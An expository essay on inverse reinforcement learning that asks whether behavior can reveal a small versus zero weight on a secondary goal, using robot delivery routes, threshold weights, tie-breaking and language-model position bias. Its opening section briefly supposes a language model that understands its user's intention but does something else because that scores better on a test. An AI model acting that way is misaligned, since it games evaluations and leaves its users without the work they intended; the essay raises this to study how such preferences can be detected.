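# Can Behavior Show Whether an Agent Gives a Goal a Small Weight or None?

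## What it means to infer a weight from behavior

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring an agent's goals from its behavior. The agent may be a person, an animal, a robot or a computer program. An observer who knows the agent's surroundings watches its choices and looks for a reward function that would make those choices the best available. A reward function is a rule that assigns a number to everything that can happen. Econometricians use a closely related family of methods, dynamic discrete choice, to infer people's preferences from their decisions over time. Rawat and Rust (2026) survey both fields in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The largest published application of IRL they know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travelers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery.

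An agent with one main goal may also have a lesser one. A driver who takes the fastest road every morning may like a sea view a little, though never enough to accept a delay, or may not care about views at all. Either way, the driver would take the same road on most mornings. Can an observer who sees only the driving tell whether the driver gives the view a small weight or none?

The same question arises for AI systems. A language model can correctly identify what its user intended and still do something else, for instance because that scores better on a test. Since the model did not misunderstand, it may give the user's intention no weight, or too little to outweigh the score. A model with a small weight would follow the intention when it does not conflict with its other goals, while a model with no weight would do so only by chance or for some other reason. This assumes that some reward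 function describes the model's behavior reasonably well, which is an empirical question.

### Environment, policy and return

The standard mathematical model of choice over time is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in some state and takes an action, and the state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. A reward function gives the agent a number at each step. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use "environment" to mean the states, actions, transition probabilities and discount factor, which is everything in the model except the reward. This separation is convenient because an observer can often see the environment, and sometimes build it, while the reward stays hidden.

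A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or its probabilities over actions, in each state. A policy's return is the expected value of r0 + γr1 + γ²r2 + ..., where r0 is the immediate reward and r1 and r2 are the rewards one and two steps later. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1, and the smaller it is, the less later rewards count. An optimal policy is one whose return no other policy exceeds, and there can be several.

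A delivery robot can take two routes to its destination. The short route earns a return of 10 but breaks a vase, while the long route earns 9 and leaves the vase intact. Discounting alone could produce this gap. If the long route takes one more step and the discount factor γ is 0.9, a delivery worth 10 by the short route is worth 9 by the long one.

### Two objectives and their units

Let R1 be the primary objective, here the delivery, and R2 the secondary objective, here the vase. The combined reward is R1 + wR2, where the weight w is non-negative. Returns are sums of rewards, so the combined return is the primary return plus w times the secondary return. If sparing the vase is worth 1 secondary unit and breaking it 0, the short route scores 10 and the long route 9 + w.

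Whether a positive weight w is small depends on the units in which the goal is measured. Suppose R2 counts spared vases and w is 0.5. If an engineer counts in hundredths of a vase instead, each spared vase adds 100 to R2, and w must be 0.005 to describe the same robot with the same behavior. Units also cause trouble when people choose weights to build an agent. *A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2020) points out that it is hard to pick weights that express a desired preference, because objectives often come in different units or scales.

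Once both objectives have units, w is an exchange rate. Keeney (2002), in *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs*, describes a value trade-off as how much an agent must gain on one objective to make up for doing less well on another. With a weight of 0.5, the robot would give up as much as half a unit of delivery return to save one vase. Whether that weight is small depends on the stakes. It doesn't change the robot's choice if saving the vase means losing 1 unit of return, but it does if the loss is only 0.1. A weight of zero stays zero in any units, so the distinction between zero and positive weights doesn't depend on the choice of units, while the distinction between small and large weights does.

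### Three hypotheses about one choice

Suppose the robot takes the short route. Three hypotheses about it fit this observation.

The zero-weight hypothesis is that w = 0, so the vase does not affect the agent's choice. The small-positive-weight hypothesis is that w is above zero but too low to make the detour worthwhile, which here means below 1. The remaining hypothesis is lexical priority, named after the way a dictionary orders words, where the second letter matters only if the first letters match. An agent with lexical priority maximizes R1 and then, among the policies that do so, maximizes R2. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022) build such agents in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*.

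| Hypothesis | Short route | Long route | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero weight | 10 | 9 | Short |
| Small positive weight (w = 0.3) | 10 | 9.3 | Short |
| Lexical priority | 10, then 0 | 9, then 1 | Short |

A gamble can distinguish lexical priority from a very small weight. Suppose a new route certainly spares the vase, and earns 10 with probability p and 9 otherwise. Its combined score is 9 + p + w. A robot with w = 0.3 is indifferent between the new route and the short one when p is 0.7, and prefers the new route at any higher p. A robot with lexical priority is not indifferent at any p. It rejects the new route at every p below 1, because the expected primary return is below 10, and accepts it at p = 1.

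This violates continuity, one of the four axioms from which von Neumann and Morgenstern derived the rule of maximizing expected utility. Continuity requires that, for any three options ranked from best to worst, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) explains that an agent that satisfies the other three axioms but not continuity compares a list of utilities in order, and that no single number can replace the list. So no value of w reproduces lexical priority across all such gambles.

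In working software, the boundary is less sharp. The learning algorithms of Skalse and colleagues estimate returns from experience and treat primary values within a small tolerance of the best as tied. With a tolerance of 1 or more, such an algorithm would send the robot the long way round.

### The feasible set

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell characterized all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. Later work calls these functions the feasible set. The set depends on how the observer assumes the agent chooses. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) defines it separately for agents that always take a best action, which are the simplest case, and for agents that choose with some randomness.

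For a finite number of states, the characterization is a list of linear inequalities. Let P be the table of next-state probabilities under the observed policy, P′ the same table for some alternative action, and R the list of rewards, one for each state. The policy is optimal exactly when

(P − P′)(I − γP)⁻¹R ≥ 0

in every state and for every alternative action, where I is the identity matrix. The part (I − γP)⁻¹R lists the return from each state if the agent follows the policy from there on. Multiplying it by P − P′ compares where the policy's action leads with where the alternative leads. The inequality therefore means that the agent never gains by departing from its policy for one step.

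Because the combined reward is linear in w, each inequality becomes a bound on w when R1 and R2 are known, and the weights that fit the behavior form an interval. For the robot, the only comparison is 10 ≥ 9 + w, so its behavior fits a weight of zero and every positive weight up to 1.

Ng and Russell regarded the size of the feasible set as a key difficulty and proposed heuristics for choosing one reward from it. They mainly suggested preferring the reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. Amin and Singh describe a common addition, a penalty that favors rewards with few non-zero entries. Both rules are sensible defaults for many purposes, but here they favor a weight of zero. The robot's margin is 10 − (9 + w), or 1 − w, which is widest at w = 0, and the penalty also favors w = 0. An observer who applied these rules would report that the robot gives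 the vase no weight, but only because of the rules, since w = 0.3 fits the behavior equally well.

### Representational and experimental unidentifiability

Amin and Singh classify ambiguity about an agent's reward function by whether any experiment could remove it. Representational unidentifiability is ambiguity between reward functions that give the same optimal behavior in every environment. Experimental unidentifiability is ambiguity that remains only because the environments tried so far do not distinguish between the candidate reward functions.

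Positive rescaling is the simplest representational case. Multiplying the whole combined reward by 5 changes neither the comparisons between policies nor the exchange rate between R1 and R2. Adding the same constant to the reward in every state also leaves behavior unchanged. For rewards attached to states, Amin and Singh prove that these two operations are the only ones that preserve behavior in every environment, so rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in four states describe the same agent as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. The constant must be added in every state, including the one where the robot rests after its delivery. A bonus for each step only until delivery would give the robot a reason to delay.

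If an agent's reward is the same everywhere, every policy is optimal for it, so no series of experiments can rule out such a reward. Observers have to assume that the agent wants something.

When rewards can depend on the move from one state to the next, a larger family of changes, called potential shaping, is harmless. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) defines it as adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ is any function that gives each state a number, with zero for states where the process ends. Over two steps, the additions are γΦ(s1) − Φ(s0) and, after discounting, γ²Φ(s2) − γΦ(s1), so the Φ(s1) terms cancel. Over a whole journey, all the added terms cancel except −Φ(s0), which depends only on where the agent started. If Φ is 4 at the robot's starting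 point, the two routes score 6 and 5 + w instead of 10 and 9 + w, and the gap between them does not change.

Ng, Harada and Russell introduced potential shaping in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999) as a way to speed up learning with extra rewards that leave the optimal policy unchanged. They also proved that any other change to the reward, apart from positive rescaling, can lead to a suboptimal policy unless one assumes more about the environment. The result holds for a given discount factor, so a shaping term built for γ = 0.9 may change the optimal policy at γ = 0.5. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) shows that richer data from the same environment does not remove the ambiguity about the agent's reward, even when the agent varies its actions at random and the observer knows its exact choice probabilities.

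Experimental unidentifiability is much larger but much easier to reduce. Skalse and colleagues prove that, in one fixed environment, the full set of optimal policies determines the reward only up to changes that keep the same actions optimal. Those changes can be large, because the reward for an action the agent never takes can be lowered by any amount. In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) study rewards that are weighted sums of known features, which include R1 + wR2, and find that even unlimited feedback from a single environment leaves some ambiguity. If the robot always takes a best action, watching it take the short route a thousand times narrows the interval for w no further than watching it once.

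Observing an agent in a new environment can reveal goals that repeated observation in the same environment cannot. Amin and Singh illustrate this with an agent that always takes a shortest path to a square x in a grid. The agent may find only x rewarding, or it may also find another square, y, less rewarding than x and pass through it whenever a shortest path to x allows. Its behavior in the original maze fits both explanations. Moving the walls shows that y does attract the agent, and a further maze shows that the agent prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4. If the agent stays where it arrives and collects the reward there at every step, and the discount factor γ is 0.9, choosing y at 4 steps over x at 11 means that y is worth at least 0.9⁷, or about 0.48, times as much as x.

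An experiment can normally distinguish a robot with w = 0.3 from one with w = 0, because some other arrangement of routes would make them behave differently. The exception is a secondary objective that consists entirely of potential shaping. Suppose R2 rewards the robot for getting closer to the door and penalizes it for moving away, in exactly the discounted form above. Then wR2 cancels out of every comparison between routes, whatever w is, so no experiment at that discount factor could reveal the weight.

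## One environment: when a small weight changes nothing

Few secondary objectives consist entirely of potential shaping, so most positive weights would affect behavior in some environment, but they may not do so in the one an observer has. The robot that chooses between a short and a long route behaves identically at every weight from 0 up to 1. A similar interval exists in every environment with finitely many states and actions. If the agent always takes a best action, then below some positive weight the secondary objective never reduces its primary return.

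### Breakpoints

Let J1(π) and J2(π) be the primary and secondary returns of a policy π. The combined return, J1(π) + wJ2(π), is a straight line when plotted against w, with value J1(π) at w = 0 and slope J2(π). This is because returns are linear in rewards, as *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) explains. A policy and an environment together determine how often the agent makes each possible move, with later moves discounted. The return is the sum of each move's discounted frequency times its reward. Changing w changes the rewards but not the frequencies.

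Suppose the robot's building has a second vase and two more routes. The garden route spares both vases. The cellar route always spares one vase and has a 50% chance of sparing the other.

| Route | Primary return | Vases spared | Combined return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Long | 9 | 1 | 9 + w |
| Cellar | 7 | 1.5 | 7 + 1.5w |
| Garden | 6 | 2 | 6 + 2w |

The short route is best up to w = 1, the long route from 1 to 3, and the garden route from 3 upwards. The best available return is therefore 10, then 9 + w, then 6 + 2w. This is a convex, piecewise linear function of w, made of straight segments that are each steeper than the one before. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) shows the same shape for weights that add up to 1, where w = 1 corresponds to a weight of one half on each objective. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement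 Learning* (2024) proves that the best return from each state is piecewise linear in the weights.

The points where segments meet are breakpoints, here at w = 1 and w = 3. The set of optimal policies changes only at a breakpoint, because two lines can change order only where they cross. Since the slope of the top line is the secondary return of the policy in use, raising w never moves the agent to a policy with less secondary return.

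This argument works only if the number of lines is finite. An agent with 10 states and 4 actions in each has 4¹⁰ (more than a million) deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state. There are also infinitely many randomized policies, but they add no breakpoints. *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (2024) shows that the returns of all policies, plotted with one axis per objective, fill a convex shape with flat sides whose corners are the returns of deterministic policies. A weighted sum of the objectives is always highest at some corner. For example, a robot that takes the long route with probability q and otherwise the short one earns 10 − q + wq. Its best q is 0 when w is below 1 and 1 when w is above 1. At the breakpoint, w = 1, all values of q are equally good.

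No weight makes the cellar route best. It beats the short route only above w = 2 and the garden route only below w = 2, and it would need a weight of 4 to beat the long route. If a robot always took the cellar route, the observer would have to conclude that no reward of the form R1 + wR2 describes the robot. The survey gives a similar example from mining. A site with some of each of two minerals may not be the most profitable at any prices, but an owner who wants to satisfy two different clients may prefer it.

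### The threshold weight

The first breakpoint above zero has a simple formula. Let J1* be the highest primary return that any policy achieves. Call the policies that achieve it primary-optimal, and let B be the highest secondary return among them. Any policy with a secondary return above B must lose some primary return, since otherwise it would be primary-optimal itself and B would not be the highest. The threshold weight w* is the lowest exchange rate at which the environment offers extra secondary return:

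w* = min [J1* − J1(π)] / [J2(π) − B], over all policies π with J2(π) > B.

In the robot's building, only the short route is primary-optimal, so B is 0. The long route loses 1 unit of primary return and spares 1 vase, a ratio of 1. The cellar loses 3 units and spares 1.5 vases, and the garden loses 4 and spares 2, so both have a ratio of 2. The threshold weight is therefore 1, and removing the cellar and the garden would not change it.

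The proof compares an arbitrary policy π with a primary-optimal policy whose secondary return is B, for any positive w below w*. If J2(π) is above B, π gains w[J2(π) − B], which is less than the primary return it loses, by the definition of w*. If J2(π) is B or lower, π is no better on either objective, so it is worse overall unless it matches on both. The optimal policies at w are therefore exactly the primary-optimal policies with secondary return B. At w*, the policy with the lowest ratio ties with them, and above w* it scores higher.

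The threshold is above zero because it is the smallest of finitely many positive ratios. Randomizing cannot lower it, since a mixture's loss and gain are averages of its policies' losses and gains. If no policy has a secondary return above B, the threshold is infinite.

The proof also shows that below the threshold, an agent with a small positive weight has the same optimal policies as an agent with lexical priority. Both maximize the primary return and then, among the policies that achieve that maximum, choose one with the highest secondary return. The earlier gamble separated the two agents by lowering the threshold. A route that spares the vase and earns 10 with probability p, and 9 otherwise, loses 1 − p on average, so it lowers the threshold to 1 − p. For any positive weight, some p below 1 makes the threshold smaller than that weight.

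A cruder lower bound on w* is the margin divided by the range. The margin is the gap in primary return between the primary-optimal policies and the best deterministic policy that falls short of them. The range is the difference between the highest and lowest secondary returns. Every deterministic policy with J2 above B loses at least the margin in primary return and gains at most the range in J2. Randomizing cannot lower the threshold, so the bound holds for all policies. For the two-route robot, the bound is 1/1, which is exact. Adding the garden route increases the range to 2 and lowers the bound to 0.5, although the threshold is still 1.

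The range of J2 is often easy to bound without examining any policies. If R2 is between 0 and 1 at each step, J2 lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9 and 100 when γ is 0.99. With a margin of 1, any weight below 0.1 in the first case, or 0.01 in the second, is too small to reduce the agent's primary return.

The cruder bound can be far too low when the agent makes many decisions. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the robot is scheduled to repeat the same delivery 20 steps later. A detour on the second delivery alone loses 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12. The margin is then 0.12 and the range is 1.12, so the bound is about 0.11. But discounting shrinks the value of the second vase by the same factor, so the ratio of loss to gain is 1 for each delivery and the true threshold is still 1.

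### When zero and small weights have the same optimal policies

At w = 0, every primary-optimal policy is optimal. At a positive weight below the threshold, only those with secondary return B are. The two sets are the same if and only if every primary-optimal policy has secondary return B. This gives the exact condition: **zero and all sufficiently small positive weights share the same optimal policies if and only if J2 is constant across the primary-optimal policies.**

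If there is only one primary-optimal policy, the condition always holds, as it does for the robot. It fails if the building gets a side door that earns 10 and spares the vase. A robot with zero weight is then indifferent between the short route and the side door, while a robot with any positive weight, even a millionth, prefers the side door. In the graph, two lines start from the same point at w = 0 with slopes of 0 and 1, so zero is a breakpoint. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Function Encoders* (2024) gives a simpler case, an agent on a line whose reward is c times its position. It should go right for any positive c and left for any negative c, so the optimal policy changes only at zero.

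Xu (2025) proves in *The Policy Cliff* that whenever an agent has two or more equally good actions in some state, an arbitrarily small change in the reward can make its policy jump. If the agent chooses evenly among m tied actions, a tiny bonus for one of them raises that action's probability from 1/m to 1. Xu uses the result to explain why small changes to training rewards can abruptly change a language model's behavior.

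Xu's proof constructs a change in reward that favors one of the tied actions, but a particular secondary objective may favor none of them. It breaks the tie only if the tied options differ in secondary return. If the side door also led past the vase and the robot broke it there too, J2 would be the same for both options, so the short route and the side door would still tie at every weight.

In multi-objective optimization, a policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does better on one objective without doing worse on another. It is only weakly Pareto optimal if another policy does better on some objectives and worse on none, but no policy does better on all of them. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that a policy that maximizes a weighted sum of the objectives is Pareto optimal if every weight is positive, but is only guaranteed to be weakly Pareto optimal if some weights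 are zero. So a perfectly optimal robot that breaks the vase when the side door is available must give the vase a weight of zero. A robot that uses the side door may give the vase a positive weight, or it may give it a weight of zero and have settled the tie by chance or habit.

So far, a policy has counted as "optimal" if it has the highest return from where the agent starts. Skalse and Abate point out that such a policy can still include bad choices in states the agent never reaches. A stricter definition requires a best action in every state. Under that definition, the same condition must hold from every state, so the secondary return from any state must not depend on which primary-optimal actions the agent takes.

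### The same interval from one-step comparisons

Listing a million policies is unnecessary. Ng and Russell's inequalities, from *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, compare the agent's policy only with single departures from it. Putting R1 + wR2 in place of the reward gives

(P − P′)(I − γP)⁻¹R1 + w(P − P′)(I − γP)⁻¹R2 ≥ 0.

Each line of this expression compares the agent's action in one state with one alternative. Let L be the primary return the agent would lose by taking the alternative once and then going back to its policy, and let G be the secondary return it would gain. The line is then L − wG ≥ 0. If G is positive, w can be at most L/G. If G and L are both negative, the agent is already giving up primary return for secondary return, and w must be at least L/G. With 10 states and 4 actions, there are 30 such comparisons.

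From the dock, the robot can move straight to the destination, breaking the vase on the way, or enter a hallway that leads to the destination one step later. Let R1 give 10 on arrival at the destination and R2 give 1 on entering the hallway, since that route spares the vase. After the delivery, the robot rests and receives no more reward. With γ = 0.9, (I − γP)⁻¹R1 is 10 at the destination and 9 in the hallway, while (I − γP)⁻¹R2 is 0 at the destination and 1 in the hallway. So L = 10 − 9 = 1 and G = 1 − 0 = 1, and the inequality is 1 − w ≥ 0.

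It is enough to check single departures because any other policy is a series of them, and if no single departure improves on the policy, no combination does either. For a policy that is lexically optimal in every state, the smallest L/G among departures with G above zero is therefore the largest weight at which the policy stays optimal in every state. If the agent could start in any state, this weight equals the threshold weight.

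The inequalities also show which weights fit a single observed choice:

| Routes available | Route taken | Weights that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Short, long | Short | 0 to 1 |
| Short, long, cellar, garden | Long | 1 to 3 |
| Short, long, cellar, garden | Cellar | None |
| Short, side door | Short | 0 only |
| Short, side door | Side door | Any |

An observer who assumes only that the agent is optimal cannot rule out a weight of zero until the agent gives up primary return, because zero satisfies every inequality unless some L is negative. To rule out every positive weight, the observer only needs to see the agent pass up a secondary gain it could have had without losing any primary return, because no positive w satisfies the inequality when L = 0 and G > 0.

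Skalse and colleagues, in their work on invariance, describe all the changes to a reward function that leave the optimal actions the same in a given environment. They call a new reward R′ an optimality-preserving transformation of R if there is a function Ψ, giving each state a number, such that

E[R′(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s) for every state s and action a,

with equality exactly when a is an optimal action under R. Here E is the average over the possible next states s′. Ψ can only be the best return available from each state under the new reward, because the condition is the Bellman equation, which has a single solution. They prove that a policy that takes every optimal action with some positive probability determines the reward up to these transformations and no further.

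Both results about small weights follow from this definition when R is R1 and R′ is R1 + wR2. The equality for every primary-optimal action gives the exact condition, that the secondary return from each state is the same whichever of those actions the agent takes. The strict inequality for every other action gives the threshold, that w is below L/G wherever G is positive. For the robot at the dock, Ψ is 10. The direct move gives exactly 10 and the hallway gives 9 + w, so the definition allows any w below 1.

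Ng and Russell's interval includes w = 1, where the two routes tie. The interval from Skalse and colleagues excludes it because they assume that the agent takes each optimal action at least some of the time. Under that assumption, a robot with w = 1 would sometimes take the long route, so a robot that never does must have a different weight. Skalse and colleagues note that without the assumption, an action the agent never takes may be just as good as the one it does take.

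### What trajectories leave out

A policy includes what the agent would do in states it never reaches. An observer usually sees only trajectories, the sequences of states and actions that occur, so two policies can differ in ways the observer doesn't see.

Suppose the robot's hallway forks into two equally long branches, and the robot would break another vase in one of them. A robot with any positive weight would choose the safe branch, while a robot with zero weight would be indifferent. But a robot that starts at the dock with a weight below 1 goes straight to the destination and never reaches the fork, so its trajectories fit every weight from 0 to 1. If the observer could read the robot's program and found that it would take the branch with the vase, only a weight of zero would fit.

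Under Amin and Singh's definition of the feasible set for trajectories, a reward fits if the unseen choices can be filled in so that the whole policy is optimal. Skalse and colleagues prove that when the agent takes every optimal action in the states it visits, its trajectories determine the reward only up to transformations that keep the same actions optimal in those states, while any actions may become optimal elsewhere. The rewards in unvisited states can therefore be almost anything, as long as leaving the visited states does not become worthwhile. For instance, the hallway could contain a very large reward if moving into it carried a large enough penalty.

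An observer may learn very little from watching a perfectly optimal agent. If a robot's best route through a 100-room building with no randomness passes through 5 rooms, the observer sees its choices only in those 5, however many times it makes the trip.

### Secondary objectives that never show

In some environments, no weight on the secondary goal can be detected from the agent's behavior, however large the weight is. This happens if and only if every primary-optimal policy also has the highest secondary return of any policy. All primary-optimal policies then have the same J2, and no other policy has a higher one, so the threshold is infinite.

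The most common reason a small weight changes nothing is probably that the same policy is best for both objectives. If the vase stood on the long route, a robot that cared about it a great deal would take the short route, just like a robot that didn't care at all. In an extreme case, the secondary objective is a positive multiple of the primary one. If R2 = cR1 with c > 0, the combined return is (1 + wc)J1, which ranks all policies in the same order as J1. A negative multiple also leaves the order unchanged, but only while the weight is small enough. If R2 = −0.1R1, the combined return is (1 − 0.1w)J1, so the order stays the same until w reaches 10. At w = 10 all policies tie, and above that the agent prefers whatever is worst for the primary objective.

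In the remaining cases, every policy has the same secondary return. One example is potential shaping, which cancels out of every comparison between policies. A constant reward c at every step is a special case of potential shaping, with Φ = −c/(1 − γ) in every state, and it adds c/(1 − γ) to every return.

Rewards for things the agent can't control also leave its choices unchanged. A robot may value sunny weather very highly, but its choices cannot show this if no route affects the weather. Skalse and Abate call a reward function trivial if every policy has the same return under it, as is true of the robot's reward for sunshine. They also prove that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order in a given environment exactly when they differ by positive rescaling, potential shaping and what they call S′-redistribution. S′-redistribution moves reward between the possible outcomes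 of an action without changing the average, as when the robot gains 1 if a coin lands heads after its delivery and loses 1 if it lands tails. Since a trivial reward ranks policies the same way as a reward of zero everywhere, the trivial rewards are exactly the combinations of potential shaping and S′-redistribution.

Changing the environment would reveal the small weight in only some of these cases. Potential shaping and positive multiples of R1 stay hidden in every environment with the same discount factor. The robot's liking for sunshine would show if it could choose which city to work in.

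### Continuous choices

The threshold exists because the agent must jump from one option to another, and a small weight cannot pay for the jump. An agent that can adjust its behavior smoothly has no such protection. Suppose the robot chooses the distance x at which it passes a vase, and the combined reward is

−(x − a)²/2 + wx.

The primary objective is highest when the robot passes at distance a, and the secondary objective increases with distance. Setting the derivative, −(x − a) + w, to zero gives x = a + w, so any positive weight makes the robot pass farther away. If a is 0.5 meters, a robot with w = 0.1 passes at 0.6 meters and one with w = 0.01 passes at 0.51 meters.

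The formula for the threshold explains the difference. Moving from a to a + t loses t²/2 of primary return and gains t of secondary return, so the ratio of loss to gain is t/2. The robot can bring this ratio as close to zero as it likes by choosing a small enough t, so any positive weight, however small, changes its choice. But the sacrifices are tiny. With w = 0.01, the robot gives up 0.00005 of primary return.

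More generally, suppose the primary reward is a smooth function f with its peak at a, and the secondary reward is a smooth function g. A small weight w on g moves the best x by about w·g′(a)/|f″(a)|. The shift is large when g changes steeply at a and f has a flat peak. If g is flat at a, for example because both rewards peak there, a small weight doesn't move the best x to first order in w.

Even with a continuous range of options, a small weight changes behavior only if the primary reward is flat at its peak, so that the first small step away from the peak loses almost no reward. The probability q of taking the long route is continuous, but the robot's threshold is still 1 because each equal increase in q reduces the primary return by the same amount.

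In Xu's analysis, the best action varies continuously with the reward if it is unique in each state and stays unique under small changes to the reward. A small change can then shift the best action slightly if the actions form a continuous range, but if there are finitely many actions, a small enough change leaves the best action the same, because there is nothing between one action and the next. Xu treats a language model's writing as a finite problem, in which each action adds one token (a word or piece of a word) from a fixed vocabulary, up to a maximum length. A language model that always chose the best token would therefore have a threshold, like the robot with its routes.

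Continuous choices can also have a threshold if the best option is at the edge of the allowed range. Suppose a robot's speed limit is 1 meter per second, its primary reward would be highest at 1.3, and its secondary objective rewards slowness. Its combined reward at speed x is −(x − 1.3)²/2 − wx. Without the limit, the best speed would be 1.3 − w. With the limit, the robot drives at exactly 1 meter per second until w exceeds 0.3. A sharp peak in the primary reward has the same effect. If the robot loses 1 unit of reward for every meter it strays from a in either direction, it stays at a for every w below 1.

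Even without a corner, detecting a small weight from a continuous choice requires precise knowledge of the primary objective. The functions −(x − a)²/2 + wx and −(x − (a + w))²/2 differ only by a constant, so a robot with a = 0.5 and w = 0.1 behaves like a robot with a = 0.6 and no weight on the vase. An observer who sees the robot pass at 0.6 meters can infer a positive weight only if they know from another source that 0.5 meters would have been best for the delivery.

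## Ties: what a choice between equally good options reveals

A small weight doesn't show in the robot's behavior when the robot must give up too much to spare the vase, but any positive weight decides the choice when it gives up nothing. Suppose the owner of the building clears the long route, so that both routes now earn 10 and the short one still leads through the vase. The short route scores 10 and the long route scores 10 + w. As with the side door, a robot with any positive weight or with lexical priority takes the long route every time.

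A robot that gives a goal zero weight may choose any of several equally good options, whether or not its choice serves that goal. Optimization researchers face the same indeterminacy when they model a leader who moves first and a follower who then responds in whatever way is best for itself. If the follower has several best responses, the leader's result depends on which one it picks. *Complexity of Bilevel Linear and Bilevel Pricing Problems* (Sugishita and Carvalho, 2025) describes two standard conventions. An optimistic follower picks the best response that suits the leader most, and a pessimistic follower picks the one that suits the leader least. Neither would give up anything for the leader, but the optimistic follower acts as if it ranked the leader's interests second in a lexical order.

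### Why a small enough weight matches lexical priority

In a finite environment, any positive weight below the threshold has the same optimal policies as lexical priority. Sugishita and Carvalho prove a version of this for linear programs that gives a suitable weight explicitly. A linear program is the problem of choosing a list of numbers x that makes a cost c·x as low as possible while satisfying a set of inequalities, Ax ≥ b. Let c1 and c2 be the primary and secondary costs, and let A, c1 and c2 contain only whole numbers. The lexical solutions minimize c1·x and then, among the solutions that do so, minimize c2·x. They are exactly the solutions that minimize

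N(c1·x) + c2·x

whenever N is at least 3ΔM. Here Δ is the largest determinant, ignoring sign, of any square block of A. To find M, add up the entries of c1, ignoring signs, do the same for c2, and take the larger sum. Dividing the whole expression by N shows that the weight on the secondary cost is 1/N.

The proof depends on whole numbers. From any solution that is not lexically best, some direction of lexical improvement has whole-number entries no larger than Δ. A step in that direction changes the primary cost by a whole number. If the primary cost falls, it falls by at least 1, which lowers the weighted sum by at least N, while the secondary cost can raise the sum by at most N/3. If the primary cost stays the same, the secondary cost falls. In both cases, the step lowers the weighted sum.

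For the robot, let x be the number of deliveries by each route, with a fixed total, and treat returns as negative costs. In the original building, where the routes earn 10 and 9, Δ is 1 and M is 19, so any weight up to 1/57 reproduces lexical priority. The true threshold is 1, so the formula is very cautious. The formula also doesn't depend on b, which contains the total number of deliveries, so the same weight works for 5 deliveries or 5,000.

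Choosing a policy in a Markov decision process is also a linear program, where x is the discounted frequency of each action in each state. The starting state appears only in b, while the transition probabilities and the discount factor appear in A. A single small weight therefore reproduces lexical priority from every starting state, but a different environment may need a smaller weight. For example, if the long route earned 9.99, a weight above 0.01 would not reproduce lexical priority.

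A small weight and lexical priority always lead to the same choice at a tie, so no number of ties can distinguish them. Distinguishing them requires an offer in which sparing the vase slightly reduces the primary return, such as the gamble described earlier.

### Coins, habits and the order of a list

Ties may still distinguish both of these from a weight of zero. If a robot that gives the vase zero weight flips a fair coin at each tie, the probability that it spares the vase ten times in a row is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. Some artificial agents do break ties at random. One of the lexicographic learning algorithms of Skalse and colleagues compares actions on each objective in turn, then picks among those that remain with equal probability. An observer who knew that the robot used such an algorithm, and saw it spare the vase in ten ties out of ten, could be fairly sure that it gives the vase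 some weight.

An indifferent agent may always pick the same option, because it loses nothing by doing so. *Revealed preference and indifferent selection* (Danan, 2006) notes that economists often assume indifferent people will visibly randomize, and argues that this assumption is hard to justify.

A fixed habit can produce the same record as a positive weight. Suppose an observer initially gives a 50% probability that the robot cares about the vase, 40% that it gives the vase zero weight and picks a route by flipping a coin, and 10% that it gives the vase zero weight and takes the long route out of habit. After the robot takes the long route ten times, the probabilities are about 83%, 0.1% and 17%. Another thousand such choices would barely change them, because a robot that cares about the vase and a robot with the habit would both take the long route every time.

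The observer can test for a habit by rearranging the options. Perhaps the robot's program goes through a list of routes and keeps the first one that no other route beats. If the long route was first in the list, moving it to second place will make such a robot break the vase. The observer should also swap the labels, since a program might favor the name "A" wherever it appears. Two positions and two labels allow four arrangements, and a robot that spares the vase in all four is not choosing by position or label. It might still always turn left, so the observer should also move the vase to the other route. A robot that cares about the vase will then change its route, but one that always turns left will not.

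Language models often have strong habits of this kind. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) analyzes 27 runs in which language models chose between texts shown in both orders. The share of choices that depended only on the order ranged from 8% to 84%, with a median of 40%. Even when the same comparison was run twice on the same day, one model picked the first text 11% of the time in one run and 49% in the other. When each pair is shown in both orders, a model that always picks the first text chooses each text half the time, as does a model that picks at random.

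A strong habit can also hide a real preference. Suppose being listed first adds b to a route's score. At a tie, the long route always wins when it is listed first, but when it is listed second it wins only if w is greater than b. With b = 0.5 and w = 0.3, the robot takes whichever route is listed first, as a robot with zero weight would. Swapping the order then shows only that w is no larger than b.

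In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) show that the order of two options affected models' choices only when the models had little other basis for choosing. They tested seven models whose internal scores researchers can read. Each model chose between two investment portfolios, described by expected return and risk, in both orders. When one portfolio was better on both counts, order decided none of the 1,260 comparisons. When a higher return came with a higher risk, order decided 14%, and when the model's estimated preferences rated the two portfolios equally, it decided 42%.

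Buchanan and Foster combined a model's internal scores from both orders to cancel the effect of position and measure what was left. Some preference remained even for the supposedly equal portfolios, so these were near-ties rather than exact ones. When Buchanan and Foster asked four models to explain their reasoning before choosing, the average effect of position became larger, and in one model it also reversed direction.

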